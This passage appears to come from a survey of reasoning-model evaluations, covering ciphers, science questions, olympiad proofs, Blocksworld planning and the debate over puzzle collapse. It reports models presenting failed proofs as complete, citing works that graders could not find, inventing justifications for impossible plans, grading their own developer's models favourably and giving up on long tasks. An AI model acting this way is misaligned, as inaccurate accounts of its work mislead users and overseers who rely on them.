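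One test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "hello" becomes "uryyb". The same rule decodes every message, so a simple program is as accurate on a strange sentence as on an ordinary one. o1-preview decoded 92% of messages correctly when the hidden text was most probable, but only 47% when least probable. It was also more accurate on probable text when translating from Pig Latin, reversing lists of words and swapping certain words with the ones before them. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning but reported its length, and o1-preview tended to use more tokens on the improbable cases.

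The researchers also compared common and rare versions of five tasks. In one task, for example, the common version was to make an acronym from the first letter of each word, and the rare version was to use the second letters. Earlier models did much worse on at least some of the rare versions. o1-preview did about equally well on both versions, scoring 100% and 99.9% on the acronyms.

Scores that close to 100% leave little room for differences, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. They gave o1-preview lists in which every word began with the letter i, and it was substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. They also compared its accuracy on ciphers with a shift of 13, which is common online, and a shift of 12, which is rare. Accuracy was similar when the hidden message was very probable, but o1-preview did worse with the shift of 12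 when the message was less probable.

The training had therefore made o1-preview much less dependent on familiar tasks, but it had not removed that dependence. Someone who tested only easy versions of the tasks would have missed what remained. McCoy and colleagues suggested that adding a component that does not work by probability, such as one that runs Python code, might help.

### Mistakes in science

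Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *SciKnowEval*, gave o1-preview and o1-mini 1,775 questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science, chosen because GPT-4o-mini had answered them wrongly. Both reasoning models beat GPT-4o at all five levels of the test. As on GPQA, the gains were uneven. They were largest in reasoning and judging safety, and limited in remembering, understanding and applying knowledge.

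Part of o1-preview's advantage may have come from the wording of the prompts. Some calculation questions came with an instruction to answer directly, without any explanation. GPT-4o had to answer these without writing any steps, while o1-preview could still reason in its hidden trace.

Feng and colleagues published several of o1-preview's failures. In one, the task was to find the average force a cushion exerts on a 0.2 kg ball that falls 1.25 m onto it and stops in 0.20 seconds, taking gravity as 10 m/s². The ball lands at √(2 × 10 × 1.25) = 5 m/s, so stopping it takes a net upward force of 0.2 × 5 / 0.20 = 5 newtons. The cushion must also support the ball's weight of 2 newtons, so the correct answer is 7 newtons. o1-preview subtracted the weight instead of adding it and answered 3. GPT-4o left out the weight and answered 5.

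Another question gave the systematic name of a molecule and asked for its molar mass. This requires working out the chemical formula and adding up the atomic masses, which gives about 555.6 grams per mole. o1-preview wrote out a detailed calculation and chose 801.2.

o1-preview also showed gaps in knowledge on open-ended questions. When Feng and colleagues asked for a laboratory procedure to measure an amino acid, it left out necessary steps and gave inconsistent concentrations and volumes. When they asked for the structure of a herbicide from a description, it gave a valid structure for the wrong molecule, while GPT-4o's structure was invalid. These examples do not show how often o1-preview made such mistakes.

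### What happened when experts graded the proofs

Early mathematics scores mostly depended on final answers. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts grade complete proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for which students qualify through contests such as the AIME. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release, so those models were very unlikely to have seen the problems in training.

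Each model attempted each problem four times, with instructions to include every step. The four graders had all been members of a national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each solution out of seven, with partial credit for significant progress, so a perfect total was 42. The graders did not know which model had written each solution in the first round. That was not fully true of five models that the team added later. The study eventually covered 11 models:

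| Model | Released before the problems were public | Average score out of 42 | Cost of all 24 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | no | 12.6 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 10.3 | $6.23 |
| o3 | no | 9.1 | $24.17 |
| o4-mini | no | 8.0 | $2.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | yes | 2.0 | $2.03 |
| Grok 3 | yes | 2.0 | free |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | yes | 1.8 | free |
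| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 1.5 | $9.03 |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 1.2 | $0.42 |
| o1-pro | yes | 1.2 | $228.15 |
| o3-mini | yes | 0.9 | $1.11 |

The original DeepSeek-R1 had scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, but it earned less than 5% of the points on the USAMO. Of the 168 solutions produced by the seven lowest-scoring models, only one, by Grok 3, received full marks. The top four models earned most of their points on Problems 1 and 4, the easiest. USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, so the need for a proof explains only part of the gap between scores on the two exams. Six problems are too few to rank the models precisely. A statistical test clearly separated the top four from most of the others but could not order the models within either group.

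Flawed logic was the most common error. Models drew conclusions that did not follow, or called a crucial step trivial without proving it. They often found a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held, as o1-mini had done on the divisor problem. A model often tried the same wrong approach in all four attempts. The models were generally good at algebra and arithmetic. All nine correct solutions to the geometry problem relied on long calculations rather than a geometric insight.

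The models also rarely indicated when a proof had failed. Petrov and colleagues observed that human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, whereas the models almost always presented their solutions as complete. The exceptions were two attempts in which o3's output stated that it could not produce a rigorous solution. On Problem 6, all four of Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts cited works that the graders could not find. A user would have needed enough expertise to check every line.

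Petrov and colleagues linked some of these habits to training that rewards a final answer. Developers commonly tell a model to put its answer in a box so that a program can find and check it. On Problem 5, QwQ correctly found that all even numbers met the condition, but then mistakenly boxed only the number 2.

The team also tried using models as graders, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet awarded far too many points, up to 22 times as many as the human graders. o4-mini's scores were much closer to the human graders' for some models, but it favoured solutions by OpenAI's models and gave o1-pro 12.8 points, compared with 1.2 from the human graders.

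### From olympiad problems to open problems

Performance on proofs improved quickly. In July 2025, four months after the USAMO test, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the IMO. Each scored 35 out of 42, the threshold for a gold medal, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026). A year earlier, Google's systems had taken two to three days to solve four problems.

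In July 2026, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu became the first AI models to earn perfect scores under the olympiad's official grading. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems after the students had finished, and that the rules barred human help. Deedy Das, an investor, reported perfect scores for four more models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jurnalul reports that AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude graded that test.

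By then models were also solving problems that no person had solved. The usual form of contamination cannot explain such results, because the training data could not have contained an existing solution. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal. In July an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpöge, announced that Claude had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about when a map defined by polynomials can be reversed. Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning.

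On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, less than a month after announcing a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and used an average of three hours of compute for each solution it found. These figures come from *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), which also reports that the results settled 90 of the 500 problems on one list of the most important open problems in mathematics.

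One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns large sets of simple equations, each relating two unknowns, in which some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations. It states that finding values that satisfy even 1% of them is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for doing so would also give efficient methods for a vast range of other difficult problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She spent weeks studying the proof with other specialists and identified its main innovation as a new way of constructing a code.

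More results in theoretical computer science followed within weeks. An OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm for 3SAT, a standard logic problem. A startup used an unreleased Claude model to prove a conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009.

Proofs like these still need checking, and many of the October manuscripts run to more than 100 pages. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, reduces the need to trust the model or a human grader. The proofs of the Unique Games and Aaronson–Ambainis conjectures both have Lean versions. But only 127 of the October manuscripts came with Lean code, and OpenAI published the model's internal reasoning for just ten, according to The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026). OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, none of which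 had a Lean proof, as thezvi notes.

A proof can also pass a computer check and still be hard to understand. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. Others quickly confirmed that the proof's Lean code compiled. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people have since cut the proof to as few as 76,000 lines of code, and that mathematicians are only beginning to understand it.

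## Could the first models plan?

Planning is another kind of problem in which a program can check the answer. A planning problem describes a starting situation, a set of possible actions and a goal, and the solver must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Specialised programs known as classical planners have done this for decades, while language models had done badly at it. Within a week or so of o1-preview's release, three researchers at Arizona State University tested it on their own planning benchmark. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported a large improvement on small problems that did not carry over to long or impossible ones. ("LRM" is their abbreviation for a large reasoning model.)

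### Blocksworld and its disguised versions

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a single hand moves blocks on a table. A state is the full list of facts at one moment: which block is on which, which are on the table, which have nothing on top, and whether the hand is empty. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, unstack it from another block, or stack it on one. Each of these four actions has preconditions and effects. To pick up a block, for example, the hand must be empty and the block must be on the table with nothing on top.

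In one of the test problems, the blue block is on the orange one and the goal is to have the orange block on the blue one. This plan works:

1. Unstack the blue block from the orange block.
2. Put the blue block on the table.
3. Pick up the orange block.
4. Stack the orange block on the blue block.

A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the goal is met at the end. For example, if a hand is full, the plan must empty it before any action that requires an empty hand. Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which lets a program check each step.

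Stacking blocks is a very old example in AI, so a model could produce a plausible plan by imitating text it has seen. An obfuscated task guards against this by changing the names and keeping the logic. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and "block b is on block c" becomes "object b craves object c". A classical planner does equally well on both versions because it does not use the names' meanings. A model that depends on remembered text about blocks should do much worse on the obfuscated version.

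This separates reasoning from recall only roughly. Familiar words may also make it easier to keep track of the state, so a lower score without them does not prove that a model relied on recall. A model might also recognise the original problem in the disguised one. Because the Mystery version was itself public, Valmeekam and his co-authors made a new one with random strings in place of the names.

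### Results on small and long problems

The benchmark, PlanBench, dates from 2022. Its main test set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps to solve. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper on the benchmark, found that GPT-3 and another early model, BLOOM, performed poorly on problems of this size. In October 2024 a follow-up by Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, added more results for o1-mini. The table compares both reasoning models with the best of ten standard models on each test:

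| Test | Best standard model (%) | o1-mini (%) | o1-preview (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 600 small problems | 62.6 | 56.6 | 97.8 |
| The same problems as Mystery Blocksworld | 4.3 | 19.1 | 52.8 |
| The same problems with random strings | 0 | 3.5 | 37.3 |
| Blocksworld, 110 problems of 20 to 40 steps | – | 0.9 | 23.6 |

The bigger change was on the Mystery version, where standard models had made almost no progress. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems even when the researchers told it which block term each strange word stood for. o1-preview solved more than half without that help. Even o1-mini, which did worse than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on ordinary Blocksworld, did far better than any standard model on the Mystery problems. Valmeekam and colleagues had regarded standard models as "approximate retrievers", but they described o1 as an approximate reasoner.

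o1-preview still depended heavily on the names, however. Its score fell by 45 percentage points on problems whose logic was the same. The further fall with random strings is harder to interpret, since the researchers changed the format of the prompt at the same time.

The long problems had 6 to 20 blocks and ordinary names. Most of the ones o1-preview solved needed fewer than 28 steps. This may be because OpenAI had capped the number of hidden reasoning tokens in the preview. The researchers suspected a cap because the number rose with the length of the plan and then levelled off. Researchers at Apple later found a similar drop in accuracy on other puzzles.

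Results on other planning tasks were equally uneven. o1-preview solved 94% of 200 problems about delivering packages and 52% of an obfuscated set. In Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes around a grid and a bad push can be impossible to undo, it solved only 12.7% of 55 problems, though Llama 3.1 405B solved none. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (2024) likewise found that o1-preview followed constraints relatively well but struggled with spatial tasks and with more abstract ones.

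### Goals that no plan can reach

A good planner should also recognise when a goal is impossible. A company checking its network, for instance, may want to know that no sequence of actions would let an attacker in. One claim at o1's launch was that the model could now identify unsolvable problems accurately.

To test this, Valmeekam and colleagues added a contradictory condition to the goals of 100 small problems, such as requiring block c to be on block d and block d to be on block c. In 27% of cases, o1-preview correctly said there was no solution. In 19% it returned an empty plan or just a dot, and in the other 54% it gave a full plan that could not work. With random strings, it recognised only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Earlier models had generally not called any problem impossible.

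The prompt may have lowered these scores. It told the model to find a plan and give only a sequence of actions, which left no obvious way to report that no plan existed. Some of the empty plans may have been attempts to report this. The full plans would still be errors, and some came with invented justifications. In one answer, o1-preview argued that block a was "on" block c because a was on b and b was on c, although the PDDL definition in the prompt ruled this out.

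There is little newer evidence on this question. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) found that language-model systems recognised unsolvable tasks in under 10% of attempts. But it used only ten such tasks and tested older standard models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They gave open models of up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about separate parts of planning. Larger models, and models with thinking switched on, were better at judging whether an action was allowed and what state it would lead to, but only a little better at judging whether a goal could be reached at all. A plan can be shown to work by following it step by step, whereas showing that no plan works means ruling out every possible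 sequence of actions. It is unclear whether the largest models have the same weakness.

### Should a planner come with a guarantee?

o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 problems, about 65 times as much as GPT-4o at $0.65, because OpenAI charged for the hidden reasoning tokens. It took 40 seconds on average for an ordinary Blocksworld problem and 111 seconds for one with random strings. Fast Downward, a free classical planner running on a personal computer, solved every problem in the 600-problem sets in about a quarter of a second each. It searches through the states that valid actions can reach, so any plan it finds is correct by construction.

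Valmeekam and colleagues concluded from this that accuracy alone was the wrong standard. A system that is usually right but sometimes confidently gives an impossible plan is unsafe where mistakes are dangerous or irreversible. Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, and a program can do it without error. They therefore recommended that a language model either translate the problem into PDDL for a classical planner or propose plans to a verifier that accepts only valid ones.

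The researchers tested the second arrangement in their October follow-up. The model proposed an answer, the verifier checked it, and if it was wrong the model received feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds. These are the results for o1-preview:

| Problem set | Alone (%) | With a verifier (%) | Rounds | Cost alone | Cost with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long Blocksworld problems | 23.6 | 98.2 | 7 | $52 | $139 |
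| Sokoban | 12.7 | 43.6 | 7 | $43 | $203 |
| Colouring a 20-point graph | 64 | 94 | 10 | $27 | $56 |
| Planning a holiday itinerary | 10 | 65 | 10 | $68 | $432 |
| Ordering visits to ten cities | 4 | 15.5 | 4 | $131 | $535 |

Some of this gain comes from having more attempts. If o1-preview had an independent 23.6% chance of solving each long Blocksworld problem in every round, it would solve about 85% of them within seven rounds, or fewer if some problems were harder than others, as these were. It actually solved 98.2%, so the feedback probably helped too. The quality of the model also mattered, since o1-mini solved only 10% of the same problems.

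The experiment supports the argument, but the guarantee covers only the plans that the system releases. The system may not find a plan at all, and it failed to find one for more than half of the Sokoban problems. Rejecting ten bad plans also doesn't show that a goal is impossible. Someone first has to describe the task in a form that the verifier can use, which is easy for Blocksworld and much harder for most everyday planning.

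Later results show that the translation can be a weak point. A planner guarantees a correct solution only to the problem it receives, which may not be the one the user meant. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models translate written problems into PDDL, correct their own errors and pass the result to a classical planner. In the revised version of the study, this raised GPT-5.4's score on Mystery Blocksworld from 33% to 100%, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% with or without the planner. On hard Sokoban problems, the same method lowered the score of the older Gemini 2.5 Flash from 78% to 20%.

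These figures are approximate because a language model graded the answers, and its repeated gradings of the same results differed by up to 12 percentage points. GPT-5.4's low score may also reflect its settings more than its ability, since the smaller and older GPT-5-mini did much better on the same benchmark without a planner.

### Reasoning models against classical planners in 2026

The newest models have largely overtaken the 2024 results. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp created 360 new problems based on a 2023 planning competition, with 45 in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld, Sokoban, running a lift and coordinating planetary rovers. The largest Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks, and some problems had known plans of more than 1,000 steps.

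Each model had one attempt at each problem and could not use tools. A program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. The researchers also made an obfuscated version of every problem with random strings:

| System | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random strings (of 360) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (standard model) | 20 | 0 | −100% |
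| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 | 0 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more problems than Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition, and the gap varied by domain. The model did much better at making sandwiches for children with allergies (44 solved against 23) and collecting spanners to tighten nuts (45 against 30), but much worse with the rovers (16 against 31) and the lift (36 against 45). If the best of the three classical planners had been used for each domain, together they would have solved 253 problems, more than any single model did. The result is better described as rough equality than as a victory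 for the model, though even equality would have seemed unlikely two years earlier.

Every model still scored lower when random strings replaced meaningful names, though the best one depended on those names much less than o1-preview had. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote considerably more reasoning on the disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

The model's traces also showed that it consistently identified four of the eight disguised domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, but never named the other four. Recognising a domain gave it no visible advantage, though recall might have helped with some problems. When the problems were disguised, the model solved seven fewer in the four domains it recognised and also seven fewer in the other four. Google's public interface shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, according to *Analysis of Optimality of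 Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, a 2026 Google DeepMind study by Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues. The model may therefore have recognised more domains than the summaries mention.

A language model can now outperform a classical planner on very large problems. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 large Blocksworld problems in about 102 seconds each, while Fast Downward solved 13 within a 300-second limit. The researchers had chosen the problems to strain classical planners, but the result still undercuts the 2024 suggestion that Fast Downward would scale easily to harder problems.

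Not every recent model does well on disguised problems. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 6.2% and Claude 4.6 scored 60.5% on 600 Mystery Blocksworld problems when the models wrote the plans themselves. GPT-5.2's low score is hard to reconcile with its perfect score on large ordinary problems unless the disguised names, the amount of reasoning or both made a great difference.

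### Shortest plans, energy and writing planners

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. On Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the towers, which always works but can take many unnecessary steps. Finding a shortest plan is harder, and the researchers judged that classical planners still had a decisive advantage at it.

Bohnet and colleagues tested this on specially built Blocksworld problems. In the main ones, each block that belonged in the final tower, or goal block, started in a separate tower. The shortest plan is then to move everything above the goal blocks to the table, at two actions per block, and stack the goal blocks in order. If seven blocks cover one goal block and three cover another, clearing all ten takes 20 actions and stacking one goal block on the other takes 2, for a total of 22.

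Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks, while the classical planners had difficulty at about 25. A planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the problems within its 60-second limit. But Gemini was inconsistent. In the experiment that increased the number of goal blocks, it solved about 58% of the problems and found a shortest plan for only 21%. When two goal blocks shared each tower, so that the simple recipe was no longer enough, it solved about the same share but found a shortest plan for 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

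Energy use is a further drawback. The classical planners in the 360-problem comparison ran on one processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners, even when both solve the same number of problems.

One response is to have a model write a planner instead of a plan. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Planning in the LLM Era* that solving each problem separately with a language model wastes work. A model could translate a family of problems into PDDL, write the code for a search, or write a program that carries out a general strategy. People could test the result once and then run it as often as they liked with little compute. The main difficulty is making sure it matches the real task, since current checks often miss errors such as an omitted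 precondition.

This approach may also help find shortest plans. Many planners use a heuristic, a quick estimate of how many steps remain. If the estimate is never too high, a suitable search is certain to return a shortest plan. *LeanPlan* (2026) combines heuristics written by language models with proofs that they never overestimate. Jendrik Seipp, who co-wrote the comparison with classical planners, made the general case for such work in his talk "LLMs don't even need to plan — they can build planners" at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026).

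## Why did accuracy collapse on longer puzzles?

o1-preview had already done much worse on long Blocksworld problems than on small ones. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported a more complete failure in newer models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust, and found that the models solved almost none beyond a certain size. The result reached the general press and started an argument about whether the models had failed to reason or had only failed to write out very long answers without a mistake.

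Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles because they doubted mathematics benchmarks. On MATH-500, a subset of the MATH problems, standard models did about as well as reasoning models when both could use the same number of tokens. The reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 AIME and further ahead on the 2025 AIME. Human contestants had scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that harder problems don't explain the wider gap, but the models scored lower. The researchers saw this as a possible sign that the 2024 problems had leaked into the training data. Puzzles let them control the difficulty and check every step. However, these puzzles are well known, and their standard solutions are probably in the training data too.

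### Four puzzles of adjustable size

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1, so 31 for five discs and 255 for eight |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one opposing checker | (n + 1)² − 1, so 24 for four of each colour |
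| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks from two stacks into a single stack in a new order | Roughly proportional to n |

The main comparison was between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, a standard model from the same family. The researchers also tested the accuracy of o3-mini and of a smaller model distilled from R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The models had to list every move, and a simulator played the moves in order. A single illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but a solution didn't have to be the shortest possible.

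### What happened as the puzzles grew

The standard models did at least as well as the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models were clearly ahead on medium-sized puzzles. Both kinds of model fell to about zero accuracy on the largest puzzles, though the reasoning models collapsed at a larger puzzle size.

With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, but the models' accuracy collapsed at around eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disc attempts and collapsed at nine. The number of moves did not fully explain the failures. The models solved more than half of the Hanoi problems that needed about 100 moves, yet they failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and at Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger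 River Crossing problems may be rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training.

As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning, but close to the point of collapse they unexpectedly began to write less, even though they were mostly far below their token limits. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers interpreted the drop as a basic limit on how well these models can use extra computation.

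The researchers also extracted every complete solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in its traces. On easy puzzles, it often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it started with wrong solutions and reached a correct one later. Past the point where accuracy collapsed, the traces contained no correct solutions.

The researchers also put a solution method in the prompt, but this made almost no difference on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, and accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. They had expected it to help a lot, because following a method should take much less work than discovering one.

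The Hanoi result is more informative than the Checker Jumping result. The Hanoi pseudocode generates the correct moves directly, so the model only had to follow it. The Checker Jumping pseudocode is a backtracking search, which tries each legal move and backs up from dead ends, so a model following it would still have had to search for the solution.

### Did the models run out of room?

Within days, the researcher Alex Lawsen published a reply written mostly by Claude Opus. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the collapse came mainly from the design of the tests.

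One objection was that long solutions may not fit within a model's output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disc solution takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, but a 13-disc solution takes about 82,000. However, accuracy collapsed with far fewer discs. An eight-disc solution needs only about 2,600 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for reasoning.

Lawsen acknowledged this in a later version and proposed instead that the models were stopping before they had to. When someone else tried to reproduce the study, a model wrote out part of a Hanoi solution and then stopped "to avoid making this too long".

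Shojaee and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. They dropped the Hanoi problems with more than 12 discs and pointed out that the first wrong move in failed eight-disc solutions typically came at around move 40 or 50 of 255, too early for the model to have run out of space for its answer.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, then started a new prompt from the position it had reached. No single answer had to be long, but the model still failed consistently from about eight discs upwards. When the researchers had two copies of the model take turns, the pair began to struggle at just four discs, often moving discs back and forth legally without getting any closer to the goal.

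There were only ten trials at each size, but the result makes it unlikely that output length explains the whole collapse. It doesn't show why the model failed, since the model still had to get 255 moves right in a row across many prompts.

A larger study later found that Lawsen's revised explanation was right for some models. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, gave six reasoning models 270 Hanoi problems with up to 12 discs, all of which fitted within the models' limits. A panel of language models then read the traces for statements that the task was too long or exceeded the model's capacity. This let the researchers separate failures in which the model gave up from those in which it tried and got the answer wrong:

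| Model | Share of failures in which the model gave up (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6 |
| o4-mini | 19.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1 |

The two models at the top are the ones whose traces Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had studied, and both gave up on nearly all of the hardest problems. This probably explains much of the fall in their token use. Giving up may also be compatible with the early mistakes the researchers found, because they analysed only answers in the requested format and so may have excluded some refusals.

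Igbinedion and colleagues call the habit "context anxiety" and link it to poor estimates of length. They asked each model afterwards how many tokens its answer had required. The estimates were about 24% too high when the trace contained such statements and 19% too low when it did not. Fine-tuning a model on successful traces without these statements reduced the habit by more than half, so it was not a fixed limit of the model.

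These percentages do not show how many problems the models could have solved by continuing. A model that gave up on 12 discs might well have made a mistake if it had continued. For the four models lower in the table, most failures were wrong answers, so a model's accuracy can collapse on this puzzle without the model giving up.

### The puzzles that had no solution

Lawsen correctly objected that the River Crossing test included puzzles with no solution and counted them as failures. A boat for three people is enough for at most five pairs, but the original study used one for six or more. A boat for two is enough for at most three pairs, and a boat for four or more is enough for any number.

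Shojaee and colleagues kept only the problems with fewer than six pairs in their revised paper. They gave a change in the puzzle's "dynamics" as the reason and did not say that the larger cases were impossible. They said the main finding was unaffected because accuracy had mostly collapsed by three pairs.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with only solvable problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take nearly 200 crossings. A simple method solves these problems. Two complete pairs cross, one pair rows back, and the cycle repeats, so no actor is ever apart from their agent.

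The hardest cases were much smaller, with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Two pairs no longer fit in the boat, so the solver has to split pairs up, and few sequences keep everyone safe. Gemini had little trouble with boats for two, the size that Apple's researchers had used with two and three pairs, so the early collapse at three pairs was a weakness of particular models. The success with 100 pairs also shows that length alone does not make an answer difficult when each step follows an easy pattern.

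Lawsen similarly argued that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi needs many moves, but a simple rule determines each one, whereas Blocks World needs fewer moves but has many options at each step. The original Blocks World prompt also asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any valid one, even though the simulator accepted both. The prompt in the revised paper asks only for a sequence of moves.

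### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Lawsen's remaining objection was that the models knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi and could show this by writing a program. He asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program in Lua that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 discs. The models were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen noted that he could not afford enough trials for a statistically reliable result.

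Shojaee and colleagues replied that programs for these puzzles are very well known and were probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without being able to work through the puzzle. They compared their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand because the teacher, who already has the answer, wants to see whether they understand the method.

Both sides were partly right, because they were describing different abilities. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) separates planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). Sinha, Arun and colleagues argue there that the models in the Apple study had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but failed in execution. The Lua programs support this reading. So does the finding that supplying a method did not help, since a model that already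 had the method would gain little from receiving it again.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "reasoning". Shojaee and colleagues count following logical steps reliably as part of reasoning, so they treat a failure of execution as a failure of reasoning, while Sinha and colleagues do not. The distinction still matters in practice, because a model that lacks a plan needs a better approach, while a model that makes slips can pass the work to a program or have each step checked.

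### How small errors add up

Even a very reliable model will eventually make a mistake if the task is long enough. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent of one another, and it never corrects them. The chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives the length H that the model completes with that probability:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

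A model that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point lets it complete tasks ten times as long. The "illusion" in the title of the paper by Sinha and colleagues is that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can finish grows quickly.

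Applied to the Tower of Hanoi, the same formula gives these chances of a perfect solution:

| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% | 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
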